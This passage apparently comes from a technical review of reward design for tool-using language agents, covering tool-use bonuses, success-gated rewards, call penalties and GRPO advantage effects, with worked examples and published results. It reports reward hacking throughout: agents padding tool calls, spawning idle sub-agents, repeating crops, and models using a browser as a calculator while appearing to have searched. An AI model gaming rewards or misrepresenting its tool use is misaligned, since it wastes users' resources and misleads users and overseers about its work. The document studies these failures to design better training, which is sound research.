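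Moonshot trains only the coordinator. The sub-agents run on fixed earlier versions of the model, and training treats their output much like the result of a tool call. Moonshot chose this arrangement because a failed task does not show whether the coordinator divided the work badly or a sub-agent mishandled a good assignment. Freezing the sub-agents makes the coordinator easier to train, but it also means that $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards an action that is very easy to repeat.

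Moonshot uses "serial collapse" to describe a coordinator doing everything itself, and "spurious parallelism" to describe one creating sub-agents without usefully dividing the work. The coordinator can create a sub-agent with one instruction and earn credit whatever happens next. Finding a good division of labour is much harder and may not improve the final answer.

Zhang describes the parallel term as a reward for speedup, but Moonshot labels it an "instantiation reward". Under Moonshot's label, an idle sub-agent can earn credit just for being created, though it would earn nothing under Zhang's description because it doesn't speed anything up.

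A coordinator can raise the finish term by assigning trivial subtasks. Suppose a shop manager wants to know what rival shops charge for 12 kettles. The coordinator creates four sub-agents and gives each one three kettles to check. One fails, so the finish rate is 75%. The coordinator then creates eight more sub-agents and asks each to repeat a price that is already in its instructions. All eight finish, so the rate rises to 11 out of 12, or 92%. Both extra rewards have gone up, but the manager is still missing three prices.

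The finish term discourages the coordinator from assigning subtasks that sub-agents can't finish or will abandon. It does not show that a subtask was necessary, that two sub-agents did different work, or that the coordinator used their results.

Moonshot also limits the length of each attempt in an unusual way. Instead of adding up every step by every agent, it counts what it calls critical steps:

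$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\right)$$

At each stage $t$, this adds the coordinator's own steps to those of the slowest sub-agent. If each kettle takes one step to check, a coordinator working alone needs 12 steps. With four sub-agents, it needs four steps, one to create them and three for them to do the work. The limit therefore favours dividing the work, and doing so evenly, since one overloaded sub-agent delays the whole stage.

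Eight more sub-agents that each take one step would raise the total number of steps in the example from 13 to 21, but the critical-step count would stay at four. Moonshot notes that creating extra subtasks brings little benefit under this measure unless it shortens the slowest branch. There is no penalty for creating them either.

The limit works together with the choice of training tasks. Moonshot wrote prompts that a single agent would struggle to complete within its budget of steps and tool calls, such as searches across many independent sources or large batches of downloads. The prompts never tell the model to work in parallel, but it may succeed only if it divides the work, so it has an incentive to delegate even without a bonus.

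This also helps explain why Moonshot could reduce $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training. According to a post on Kimi's website, the approach encourages parallelism early and gradually shifts the focus to task success.

Moonshot's training curves show accuracy and parallelism rising together, which is not the pattern of inflation. On tasks that required collecting many items from the web, its swarm of agents scored 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and cut the time by a factor of up to 4.5. Moonshot says the finish term is meant to prevent spurious parallelism, but its description of the reward doesn't include a measured run in which that behaviour took over. It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the finish term, the step limit, the choice of tasks or the falling weights.

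Tests of the finished model gave mixed results. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models as coordinators, measuring how many sub-agents ran at once and how much time this saved. Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once but did not save more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with only a moderate number. Gao and colleagues conclude that the structure of the work matters more than the number of sub-agents.

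The test doesn't support the idea that Kimi K2.5 ran so many sub-agents because of Moonshot's bonus. Another model, Qwen3.5, also ran unusually many. Gao and colleagues used their own framework, in which the coordinator could not call tools itself and had to delegate even when delegation was unnecessary. This setup was quite different from Kimi K2.5's training, where the model could choose whether to delegate.

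### A capped bonus for parallel reasoning

Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a smaller bonus for a similar purpose in *ThreadWeaver* and reported no clear sign of reward hacking. Their model solves maths problems by splitting its reasoning into parallel threads and then joining the results. These threads are stretches of text rather than tool calls, but the risk is similar because a model could earn more reward by opening threads it doesn't need.

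A correct answer earns 1 point, and only a correct answer can earn the bonus, which is

$$\min(0.5\,\eta,\ 0.2) \quad\text{with}\quad \eta = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{longest}}}{L_{\text{total}}}$$

$L_{\text{total}}$ is the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the whole attempt, and $L_{\text{longest}}$ is the number along its longest path, which determines how long a user has to wait. If an attempt has 10,000 tokens and 8,000 of them are on the longest path, then $\eta$ is 0.2 and the bonus is 0.1.

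The model can increase $\eta$ by moving work into parallel threads to shorten the longest path, as Lian and colleagues wanted, or by leaving that path alone and adding useless text in other threads. In the example, a redundant thread of 3,400 tokens would bring the total to 13,400 and double the bonus to 0.2, its maximum, without saving any time.

Lian and colleagues attribute the absence of clear reward hacking to the small, capped bonus, earlier fine-tuning on good examples of parallel reasoning, and a limit of 40,000 tokens per attempt. On average across six maths tests, the final model was about as accurate as one trained to reason in a single sequence (71.9% against 72.2%), and its longest path was shorter (13,200 tokens against 15,100).

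One of their own comparisons suggests that the cap was not enough by itself. They trained the model with the standard GRPO advantage and again without the division by the standard deviation. These are the results on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems:

| Advantage | Accuracy | Total tokens | Longest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by the standard deviation | 74.8% | 30,100 | 18,700 |
| Average subtracted only | 79.9% | 21,100 | 16,900 |

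The model trained with the division wrote about 43% more text and took longer to reach an answer, but was less accurate. It was also more parallel by the measure that earns the bonus. The averages in the table give an $\eta$ of about 0.38 with the division and 0.20 without it, so a correct answer would earn a bonus of roughly 0.19 instead of 0.10. Multiplying the reward for a correct answer by the accuracy gives an average reward of about 0.89 with the division and 0.88 without it. This calculation is rough because each attempt has its own $\eta$ and cap, but it suggests that the less accurate model received about as much reward as the other.

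Lian and colleagues trace the problem to the division, which cancels the effect of keeping the bonus small, as in the example of four failed refunds. Giving the bonus only for correct answers moves the problem from groups where every attempt fails to groups where every attempt succeeds, which are common on easy tasks.

This result is more informative than most reports of reward hacking because Lian and colleagues changed one part of the algorithm and measured both accuracy and the quantity that earned the bonus. However, it compares only one training run with another. It also concerns reasoning threads, so the size of the effect may not carry over to tool calls, which take time to return and can change the environment.

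### Calculator hacking in ChatGPT

OpenAI found that models it had already released were using their browser tool as a calculator, for instance to work out a simple sum, while behaving as if they had performed a search. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call this "calculator hacking" in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1.

OpenAI also tested for this behaviour in GPT-5.4, as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", and grouped it with other deceptive behaviours. The harm to the user differs from the waste caused by padding, because a user who believes the model searched the web may trust the answer more than it deserves, even if the model made only one call.

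Williams and colleagues came across calculator hacking while developing a way to predict how a new model will behave after release. They take real conversations with an older model, remove its last reply and have the new model write a replacement. Another model then grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They found that this kind of automated audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out.

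Predicting how often the behavior would happen was much harder. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns of conversation, but the observed rate was 35.2, or about one in every 2,800. The forecast was off by a factor of 21, the largest error in any category.

To check whether the problem was that people had started asking different questions, the researchers had GPT-5.4 redo replies in its own conversations and compared the results with what it had originally done. Most of their large errors, apparently including this one, came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They suspect the main cause was a separate system for generating replies, which they have since fixed. Without these differences, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

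Tests for empty tool calls before release may make the problem look rare if their tools are unrealistic, because whether a model really searches can depend on how its tools behave. Williams and colleagues had some success making tests of coding agents more realistic by having another model imitate the tools. With no extra information, its imitations fooled a model acting as judge only 11.6% of the time. With access to the original conversation, the matching code, a database of past tool results and read-only network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, where 50% would mean the judge did no better than chance.

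Calculator hacking may have had nothing to do with a reward for tool calls. It looks like what a bonus for using the browser might produce, but that resemblance is not evidence of the cause. Williams and colleagues classify it as reward hacking, but they measured how often it happens, not which reward produced it.

### What the cases share

Models generally learned the easiest action that earned the reward. For example, a model given a bonus for including code wrote one block of comments, and one given a bonus for finding the right rotation tried them all. Tool calls therefore multiplied only when another call could earn a reward. A developer watching only for a rising call count would have missed the code blocks that contained nothing but comments.

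Fine-tuning on good examples before reinforcement learning also seems to help. DeepEyesV2, CodeVision and ThreadWeaver all ended up including this stage, and Guo and colleagues found that CodeVision barely improved without it. This fits the idea that a model is more likely to take an empty action when it can't yet perform the useful one. But fine-tuning did not prevent the needless rotations, so it is at best a partial defence.

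These cases don't show how often a bonus for tool use goes wrong. Most are single training runs, and the developers usually changed several things at once to fix the problem. The main exceptions are Guo and colleagues' comparison of rewards and Lian and colleagues' comparison of advantages, but even they report only one result for each version. Without repeated runs, it is hard to tell how much of a difference of a few points is due to chance.

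Selective reporting is also a problem. Developers have good reason to describe a reward hack when it explains why they needed a new method, and much less reason to write about a bonus that worked. The S1-VL model, for example, received a one-time bonus and kept using its tools, with no report of a collapse into empty calls. There may be many more runs like that.

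## Paying for tool use only when the task succeeds

A gated bonus removes the reward for padding a failed attempt, because only successful attempts can earn it. The usual version comes from DeepEyes, the image model whose bonus Hong and colleagues borrowed. *Diversity Over Frequency* writes the DeepEyes reward as

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] + b\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\cdot\mathbf{1}[N \geq 1]$$

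where $N$ is the number of tool calls and $b$ the size of the bonus. A correct answer earns 1 without tools and $1 + b$ with them. A wrong answer earns nothing, however many calls came before it.

The four failed refund attempts made 2, 4, 6 and 8 calls. An ungated bonus for each call gave the longest failure an advantage of +1.34, however small the bonus. With the gate, which gives the bonus only when the task succeeds, all four score 0, so the agent learns nothing from the group.

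The gated bonus has no effect on training for refund tasks. The agent can't create a refund without calling a tool, so every success scores $1 + b$ and every failure scores 0. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels the factor of $1 + b$. The bonus changes behaviour only on tasks that the agent can complete either with or without tools.

### One pointless call

Suppose a customer says that a kettle costs £40 and asks what two would cost. The agent makes four attempts and answers £80 each time, but in three of them it needlessly looks up an order first. Those three score $1 + b$, where $b$ is the bonus for using a tool, and the fourth scores 1. Under GRPO, the three attempts with a lookup get an advantage of +0.58 and the direct answer gets −1.73, whatever the size of the bonus. Without the bonus, all four would score 1 and get an advantage of zero.

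Once all four attempts include a lookup, they earn equal rewards again, and training no longer favors adding lookups. The DeepEyes rule should therefore lead to about one call per question on easy tasks, rather than a count that keeps rising. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) found in *FaithEyes* that DeepEyes averaged 1.0 calls per question on each of three tests of fine detail in large images. This fits the prediction, although a single crop can be useful on such tests.

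Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026) report more direct evidence of pointless calls in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an image model with the DeepEyes rule, read through its attempts, and found that it often wrote its answer before calling the tools. Those calls can't have helped to find the answer, but they still earn the bonus.

### OpenReward with and without the gate

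*OpenReward* trains a model to pick the better of two long answers to a question, using three search tools that cover Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature. A correct pick earns 1 point. Choosing the right tools adds up to half a point, but only if the pick is also correct.

This design avoided both over-searching and lazy searching. Over-searching appeared without the gate, in both training and testing, and lazy searching appeared when only correct picks earned reward. The comparison includes reward curves but no call counts, so the size of either problem is unclear.

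The paper reports that doubling the maximum tool-use bonus from half a point to a full point made no statistically significant difference, with average accuracies of 86.9% and 89.6%. So giving the bonus only when the task succeeded seems to have mattered more than the size of the bonus.

One reason is that the gate makes a correct answer worth more. A model that always chooses the right tools but ignores their results and guesses between two possible answers is right half the time, so it averages 0.75 points with the gate and 1 without it. A model that reads the results and is right 90% of the time averages 1.35 with the gate and 1.4 without it. Reading the results therefore adds 0.6 points with the gate and 0.4 without it. However, the guesser still gets the bonus half the time, and guessing earns the bonus most often on questions with few possible answers.

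The tasks also suited a gate because searching helped. A model that judged without tools reached 68.0% after further training on the same data, compared with 91.3% for OpenReward. When tools make that much difference, the bonus for using them and the reward for a correct pick go to mostly the same attempts.

### More tool use for little more accuracy

*Diversity Over Frequency* tested the DeepEyes rule on tasks where tools help less. The questions were about three-dimensional space in ordinary photographs, such as which way a person is facing. The only tool zooms in on part of the picture. Every run started from Mini-o3, a model that could already zoom, and trained it on 1,200 questions.

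| Training | Attempts using the tool at the end | 3DSRBench accuracy | CV-Bench-3D accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Mini-o3) | about 20% | 54.5% | 77.6% |
| Correct answers only | about 2% | 59.2% | 76.7% |
| Gated bonus | 100% | 59.9% | 74.5% |
| Correct answers, varied output | about 3% | 62.9% | 78.8% |

3DSRBench was the main test, and CV-Bench-3D measured whether the training carried over to other questions about depth and distance. The 20% figure for Mini-o3 is its rate at the start of training.

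Accuracy rose by 5.4 points in the gated run, where tool use also rose, and by 4.7 points in the run without a bonus, where the model almost stopped using the tool. The bonus can therefore account for at most 0.7 points of the improvement, and a gap that small could come from chance differences between runs. A reader who saw only the gated run might conclude that the extra calls improved accuracy. On CV-Bench-3D, the model with the bonus did worst.

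The extra calls mostly produced crops of the same places. At training step 40, the model with the gated bonus made about three times as many crops per question as the model without it. But crops from different attempts overlapped just as much for both models (0.557 with the bonus and 0.554 without, where 1 would mean identical crops), and they were about equally relevant to the question.

The best run added a term that kept the model's output varied and gave no reward for tool use. The model ended up hardly using the zoom, but the zoom had mattered during training, since the same method with tools banned reached only 57.8%. The designers conclude that early tool use works like scaffolding, helping the model learn reasoning it can later do without the tool. If they are right, a bonus that holds tool use at 100% keeps the model using the tool after it no longer needs to.

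A smaller experiment with medical images and a wider set of tools gave the same ranking: 46.3% for correct answers only, 47.2% with the gated bonus and 48.8% with varied output.

### Questions the model always gets wrong

Wang and colleagues object to rewarding tool use only when the task succeeds, but for a different reason. On a question the model can't answer, no attempt can earn the tool reward, so well-made calls and broken ones score the same. Their model works on images by writing Python, and small models often write cropping code that fails to run.

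One experiment compared a gated tool reward, given only when the answer is correct, with one given whether or not the answer is correct. In the gated run, the share of tool calls that failed to execute spiked twice, to about 18%. The average number of calls then fell towards zero and never recovered. With the other reward, failures stayed low and the model settled at about one call per attempt.

Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the missing signal on hard questions. Two smaller parts of the reward, one for correct format and one for an answer that follows from the reasoning, still distinguished failed attempts from one another, but neither checks that the code runs.

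At first sight this contradicts *Diversity Over Frequency*, where a gated bonus pushed tool use up to 100%. Hu and colleagues' formula, in which tool use grows when the success rate with tools ($C$) exceeds the rate without them ($D$), suggests how both results could occur. Replacing success rates with average rewards gives a rough condition for each kind of bonus:

$$\text{gated: } (1+b)\,C > D \qquad\qquad \text{ungated: } C + b > D$$

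Wang and colleagues gave their tool reward a weight of 0.2. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly without code, a gated bonus favours code only if the model succeeds more than 50% of the time with it. An ungated bonus lowers that threshold to 40%. Broken code reduces the success rate with code and can push a gated run below its threshold. The model then makes fewer calls and has less chance to learn to write better ones. Mini-o3 had already been trained with its zoom tool, which takes only a set of coordinates and is much harder to break.

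Wang and colleagues report failures and call counts for the gated run, but not accuracy. The model may have lost a useful tool, or it may have been better off without it, like the model Hu and colleagues studied.

### Can an independent reward bring inflation back?

The independent reward is the share of calls that help:

$$r_{\text{tool}} = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{fail}} + n_{\text{unhelpful}}}{n_{\text{tool}}}$$

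Here $n_{\text{tool}}$ is the number of calls, $n_{\text{fail}}$ the number that fail to run and $n_{\text{unhelpful}}$ the number that produce an unhelpful image. A second copy of the model, with different instructions, receives the question and the processed image and labels the image unhelpful if it doesn't show what the question is about.

The reward depends on the share of calls that are helpful, so the model gets the full amount for one helpful call or for five. Adding a useless call to a single helpful one halves the reward. Failed attempts can also receive it, but it adds at most 0.2 points, so a wrong answer can't outscore a right one. When every attempt at a question fails, the model still learns to make a helpful call, as Wang and colleagues intend.

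Under this formula, the model can still raise its reward by repeating a good crop. Suppose the first crop misses its target and the second one hits it, so the share of approved crops is 1/2. If the model repeats the second crop, the judge will probably approve it again, since it doesn't see the earlier images, and the share rises to 2/3. With the limit of five calls, the model can reach 4/5. The extra reward is only 0.06 points, but GRPO can magnify a difference that small when the attempts otherwise earn the same reward.

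The reported runs showed no such inflation. Wang and colleagues trained versions with weights from 0.1 to 0.8, and the average stayed at around one call in all of them. But accuracy peaked at a weight of 0.2 and fell at larger weights, most sharply on reasoning questions. Wang and colleagues explain this as the model giving up correct answers to make calls that the judge scores highly. So the independent reward appears to resist inflation, but it depends on the judge in a way that a gated bonus doesn't.

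### Teaching tools first and answers afterwards

Dong and colleagues avoid the choice by splitting training into two stages. Their model can zoom, rotate, flip, and draw points or lines. The first stage rewards only correct use of these tools, which a program checks against known solutions, such as the region to crop or the rotation that makes a document upright. The second stage rewards correct answers and format, with no bonus for using tools.

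The first stage can also inflate tool use. One part of the reward scores the best tool result anywhere in the attempt, so another call can raise the score but can't lower it. When Dong and colleagues used that part alone, the model made a very large number of calls, many of them redundant. A second part scores only the image the model names in its answer. Used alone, it made the model cautious and limited its exploration. The final design averages the two parts.

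Dong and colleagues compared their method with three others on 11 tests. The table shows scores on two of the tests and a simple average across all 11. The first test uses documents that may be rotated or flipped. The second, V*-C, is part of a test of small details in large pictures.

| Reward during training | Rotated or flipped documents | V*-C | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 62.6 | 89.5 | 64.3 |
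| Correct answers and gated bonus | 71.1 | 80.3 | 63.4 |
| Correct answers and tool checks together | 58.1 | 89.5 | 62.3 |
| Tool checks first, then correct answers | 77.3 | 89.4 | 67.8 |

The gated bonus helped a lot with rotated documents, where the model has to fix the image before it can read the text, but it did worse than rewarding answers alone on seven of the 11 tests. Combining the tool checks with the reward for answers in a single stage didn't help either, so the gain from the two-stage method can't come just from the extra information in those checks. Longer training may explain part of the gain, since each stage ran for 200 steps.

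The two-stage model made three to five calls per question during the second stage, even though that stage didn't reward tool calls. The model trained on answers alone stayed near one call, and the gated bonus raised that only modestly. Dong and colleagues take the higher count as a sign that the first stage taught a lasting habit of reasoning with tools.

Some of the model's tool calls are probably unnecessary. One version averaged 4.26 calls per question on the rotated documents. Across the document tests, two thirds of the calls were rotations or flips, which suggests nearly three per question. But a single rotation or flip can correct any of these documents, and about three in ten are already upright. The model seems to turn the page until it looks right, as CodeVision did. The extra turns take time but don't stop it from answering.

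The choice of training examples also affected tool use. An earlier version, whose first training stage included upright documents, averaged 6.98 calls on the rotated documents and scored 67.1. Removing the upright documents cut the average to 4.26 calls and raised the score to 79.4.

### Two systems that may not use a gate

Zhang says that two systems for training teams of agents prevent redundant calls by making the tool reward depend on the task's outcome. The systems' own descriptions only partly support this.

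The first, MATPO, from *Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization* (2025), uses one model as both a planner, which divides up the task, and the workers that carry out the parts. The planner and workers share a reward based on the accuracy of the planner's final answer. A tool call can therefore earn credit only through the outcome, as Zhang says, but this is an ordinary outcome reward, with no separate reward for tool use to make conditional on success. The reward doesn't encourage adding calls to an attempt that would succeed anyway, though it reinforces any needless calls in a successful attempt.

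*Agent Lightning* (2025) is a framework for training existing agents. It can convert monitoring data from an agent's run into intermediate rewards, to give it feedback before the end of a long task. The description of this feature doesn't make the rewards conditional on the task succeeding. A developer could add that condition, but without it, an agent rewarded for calls that run properly could earn more by making unnecessary calls, as with any other ungated bonus.

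### When a gate helps and when it starves learning

Whether it is a good idea to reward tool use only when the task succeeds depends largely on the training questions. Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, sort questions by how much a tool's result changes the model's chance of success. They stop an attempt partway through, let the model finish it several times with the tool's result and several times without, and compare how often it is right in each case.

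A tool-use bonus given only when the task succeeds works best on questions that the model gets right with the tool's result but wrong without it, because the tool helped in most of the attempts that earn the bonus. The bonus rewards unnecessary calls on questions the model gets right either way, and the model never earns it on questions it gets wrong either way.

Cui and colleagues also identify questions where success depends on whether the model happens to reason well, and the tool makes little difference. Training can reinforce a tool call on such a question just because it occurred in a lucky attempt. This can happen with any outcome reward, and a gated bonus makes it worse by adding extra reward when a call and a success coincide.

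In one study, researchers rewarded a model only for correct answers and varied the mix of training questions. With the standard mix, the model called a tool on 45.2% of test questions. Quadrupling the weight of questions where tools help raised that to 98.1%, and quadrupling the weight of questions where tools do harm cut it to 6.9%. Average accuracy on tests of visual perception fell from 82.6% to 81.2% with the first change and to 77.3% with the second. A developer who sees tool use rise or fall sharply under a bonus given only for successful tasks should therefore check the mix of questions before attributing the change to the bonus.

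A gate is hardest to justify at the start of training, when many groups may contain no success. In those groups, the gated bonus adds nothing, and the agent gets no credit for learning to write a valid call or find the right record. It needs other help, such as demonstrations, a first stage like the one Dong and colleagues used, or some credit for partial progress.

Rewarding tool use only when the task succeeds is more useful once the agent sometimes succeeds with its tools but is starting to use them less because guessing is easier. This was the case with OpenReward's tasks.

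## Why calls also multiply when nothing pays for them, and what penalties do

Removing a tool-use bonus takes away one reason to make extra calls, but a reward based only on task success still doesn't discourage them. A refund agent that completes its task scores 1 whether it looks up the order once or a dozen times. Developers often add a penalty for calls for this reason, but if the penalty is too strong, the agent stops using tools it needs.

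### Calls as free insurance

An extra call sometimes turns up a missing fact and rarely spoils an answer, so attempts with more calls may succeed slightly more often. If the reward doesn't penalize calls, even a tiny gain in accuracy is enough for training to reinforce them. In *Learning When to Use Tools*, Srinivasan describes tool calls under an answer-only reward as "free insurance".

Srinivasan's student project used a small neural network rather than a language model. The simulated tasks called for a calculator, a fact lookup or both. Without the right tools, the network had a fixed 90% chance of success on easy tasks, 50% on medium ones and 10% on hard ones. With them, its chance was about 100%. Given a reward for correct answers and a penalty of only 0.01 per step, the network averaged 1.32 calls per task and used tools even on easy tasks.

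The calls were useful, though Srinivasan describes them as overuse. A program that knew in advance which tools each task required averaged 1.30 calls. On easy tasks, the calls raised accuracy by about ten points, and whether that gain justifies them depends on the price of a call. The small penalty per step may also have been enough to discourage useless calls.

Language-model agents make useless calls. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, examined 221 attempts at GAIA, a set of long research tasks, by two sizes of the open model Qwen3.5. They found that 82.8% of the attempts included at least one call that the model could have skipped or merged with its neighbour, and they classed 68% of all calls as removable. The problem was about as common in both models, which Ye and colleagues take as a sign that the training objective is to blame rather than a lack of ability. That is a reasonable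 guess, but the models come from the same developer and share a lot besides their training objective.

### A search agent without its penalties

Verma's search agent is a 4-billion-parameter model that answers factual questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Its calls multiplied even though it got no reward for making them. The full reward starts with F1, which measures how closely the words of the answer match the reference answer. It then adds credit for answers that the retrieved text supports, and subtracts penalties for the number of calls, near-duplicate queries and malformed calls.

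When Verma removed everything except F1 from the reward, the redundant queries appeared and accuracy did not improve. Verma's explanation, which resembles Srinivasan's, is that more searches occasionally help and rarely hurt, so their number gradually rises unless something discourages them.

The run dropped four terms at once, so the account can't show that the missing search penalty caused the problem. A run that removed only that penalty stopped too early to show whether it was the cause, and a run that removed only the duplicate-query penalty had not started.

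The repeated searches could also be a symptom of training collapse. Verma reports that the F1-only run's gradients died away and its output lost variety, and stopped the run at around step 600. A small gain in accuracy would also have been easy to miss, because two evaluations of the project's best model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has not resolved the difference.

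The account is a good reason to watch for duplicate queries when training rewards only the answer, but it doesn't show that they are the normal result. The number of calls can also fall under this kind of reward, as it did in the image model that Hu and colleagues trained.

### Habits picked up from successful attempts

An agent can also learn to make a needless call because that call accompanied success on other tasks. Yang and colleagues showed this with their tagged questions, rewarding only correct answers. Their training set had 500 factual questions, where a web search helps, and 500 maths problems, where running Python helps. In each run, they attached one meaningless cue to every question of one kind. After 30 training steps, they gave the agent maths problems with and without the cue and compared how often it searched the web.

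| Cue attached to the factual questions in training | Rise in search rate on DeepMath (hard problems) | Rise in search rate on GSM8K (school maths) |
|---|---|---|
| Label resembling a web index | 19.9 points | 39.2 points |
| "Reference" tag | 7.7 points | 20.1 points |
| Instruction to put the answer in tags | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Header from a Python notebook | 3.5 points | 0.5 points |

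Adding one of these cues at test time raised the search rate by at most 1.8 points in agents trained without them. The notebook header had little effect even though it appeared with the factual questions as consistently as the other cues did, so the habit formed more readily when the cue looked related to searching.

The same thing didn't happen with Python. When Yang and colleagues attached code-like cues to the maths problems in training, the agent made barely more needless Python calls on factual questions than an agent trained without cues. They argue that this is because the agent had learned only the factual task. Its validation accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on maths problems. They conclude that an agent forms the habit only for a tool it has learned to use well.

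This fits how GRPO works. On a factual question, attempts that search tend to score higher than attempts that don't, so training reinforces searching, and the cue to search is there every time. If running Python gives a maths attempt no advantage over the others in its group, training has little to reinforce. But the comparison covers only two tools, which differ in many other ways, and each condition had only one training run.

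The habit also needed a strong association between the cue and factual questions. Yang and colleagues used the instruction about answer tags as the cue and varied the share of cued questions that were factual. At 80%, the cue still raised the search rate on DeepMath by 11.7 points, but at 70% it had no effect. A developer who finds this kind of habit might therefore be able to remove it by changing the mix of training questions, without penalizing calls.

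### A flat price for every call

The simplest penalty subtracts a fixed amount $c$ for each of the $N$ calls:

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{success}] - cN$$

The refund task needs three calls, so an agent that attempts it properly and succeeds with probability $p$ earns $p - 3c$ on average. An agent that apologizes to the customer and makes no calls always fails and earns 0. The table shows the average reward for attempting the task.

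| Success rate | $c = 0.01$ | $c = 0.1$ | $c = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.87 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| 50% | 0.47 | 0.20 | −0.70 |
| 10% | 0.07 | −0.20 | −1.10 |

Doing nothing is the better policy wherever the figure is negative. At $c = 0.4$ that is true even for an agent that always succeeds, because the penalties for three calls total 1.2 points and the refund earns only 1. A penalty of 0.1 looks harmless for a trained agent but is too high for a beginner that succeeds one time in ten. If the beginner stops making calls, it can't create any refunds, so it never learns to create them reliably.

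Under GRPO, even a tiny penalty on calls can be dangerous, because its size $c$ cancels out just as $b$ did. In the earlier example of four failed attempts with 2, 4, 6 and 8 calls, replacing the bonus with a penalty gives the two-call attempt the advantage of +1.34. An agent with a 10% success rate fails all eight attempts at a task 43% of the time. In those groups, it can learn only from the penalty, which trains it to make fewer calls. *Learning When Not to Act* warns that strong penalties early in training may push agents into avoiding tools instead of learning when they help. The arithmetic suggests that a weak penalty could do the same under GRPO.

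As Srinivasan raised the penalty in steps from 0 to 1, the average number of calls fell from 1.29 to zero, and accuracy fell from 99.8% to 53.5%, the level without tools. The network dropped the least valuable calls first. At a penalty of 0.1 it had stopped using tools on easy tasks, at 0.5 it used them only on hard ones, and at 1 it didn't use them at all, because a penalty of 1 outweighs a 0.9 gain in the chance of success.

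This is how a flat penalty ought to work, but the simulation made it easy because its tools always returned the right result. A language model may have to learn to write working calls while the penalty already applies. Srinivasan's best setting, 0.1, is also less informative than it looks, because the score used to choose it deducts 0.1 per call, so a training penalty of the same size was likely to do well.

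### Charging only successful attempts

A developer can avoid rewarding inaction by applying the penalty only when the task succeeds. Verma's full reward does this with

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,A$$

where $A$ is the credit for supported answers minus the three penalties, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The multiplier $F_1\,\sigma(F_1)$ is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when $F_1$ is 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect match. A wrong answer therefore earns nothing, however few searches the agent made.

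An earlier version added $A$ in full whether or not the answer was right. By step 1,000 the agent had dropped to about one query per question. Its training score was about 0.50, but its accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. (Verma writes that the agent had learned to search a lot, which doesn't match the query count.) The search penalty may not be the only cause, since credit for answers that merely looked well supported probably contributed too.

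A penalty that applies only to successful attempts leaves calls in failed attempts unpenalized, however many there are, and those calls can be a large part of the waste. In Ye and colleagues' tests, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 used up its limit of 20 calls in 15.6% of attempts, and almost all of those attempts gave a wrong answer.

### Measuring against the shortest success

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, also make the reward for efficiency depend on a correct answer. Their method, OTC-PO, multiplies the reward for correctness by an efficiency score. The version for PPO, an older algorithm that doesn't compare attempts at the same question, uses

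$$r_{\text{tool}} = \cos\!\left(\frac{m\pi}{2m + k}\right)$$

where $m$ is the number of calls and $k$ is a constant that controls how quickly the score falls. With $k = 4$, a refund with three calls scores 0.59 and one with 14 calls scores 0.20. The score approaches zero but never reaches it, so any success beats doing nothing.

That formula lowers the score on every task that needs many calls, even if the agent wastes none. The GRPO version instead compares each attempt with the fewest calls in any correct attempt at the same question. If the shortest correct attempt at the refund took three calls, the target is three. The method can also keep the lowest number found across training, so the target falls whenever the agent finds a shorter solution.

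Wang and colleagues report up to 68.3% fewer calls with comparable accuracy, and a rise of up to 215.4% in "tool productivity", the number of correct answers divided by the number of calls. This measure can rise even when accuracy falls. An agent that gets 60 answers right with 200 calls has a productivity of 0.30. If it drops to 40 right answers with 60 calls, its productivity more than doubles to 0.67, although it gets a third fewer answers right.

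Others have found such losses. *AdaTIR* (2026), which proposes a penalty that adjusts for each question's difficulty, reports that OTC-PO lowers accuracy, by 14.2% in one case. The comparison is loose because it sets OTC-PO's published results, with up to three calls allowed, against AdaTIR's results with only one. Ye and colleagues' comparison is more useful because they trained three sizes of Qwen3.5 with OTC-PO themselves. HotpotQA, in the last row, consists of questions that require combining facts from more than one source.

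| Model size and test | Calls before and after | Success before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, GAIA | 8.27 → 4.14 | 27.5% → 28.1% |
| 9 billion, GAIA | 8.26 → 5.01 | 40.2% → 40.6% |
| 27 billion, GAIA | 10.66 → 5.57 | 51.3% → 52.1% |
| 4 billion, HotpotQA | 2.89 → 0.77 | 45.2% → 30.6% |

On GAIA, OTC-PO removed 39% to 50% of the calls without lowering the success rate. On HotpotQA there was much less to remove, and the smallest model made less than one call per question and lost nearly 15 points.

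The 27-billion-parameter run then collapsed. After step 300 it averaged 0.01 calls per attempt, so the table shows an earlier version of that model. The smaller models did not collapse.

A moving target can cause this when guesses sometimes succeed. Suppose seven of the eight attempts in a group look up a fact and answer correctly, and the eighth guesses correctly with no calls. The guess sets the target at zero, so the seven lookups now look wasteful, even though the same guess would fail most of the time. As guessing becomes more common, lucky guesses appear in more groups. Once every attempt makes no calls, there are no successful searches for training to reinforce, so the agent can't relearn to search. The refund agent doesn't have this problem because it can't create a refund by guessing.

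### Fixing the target before training

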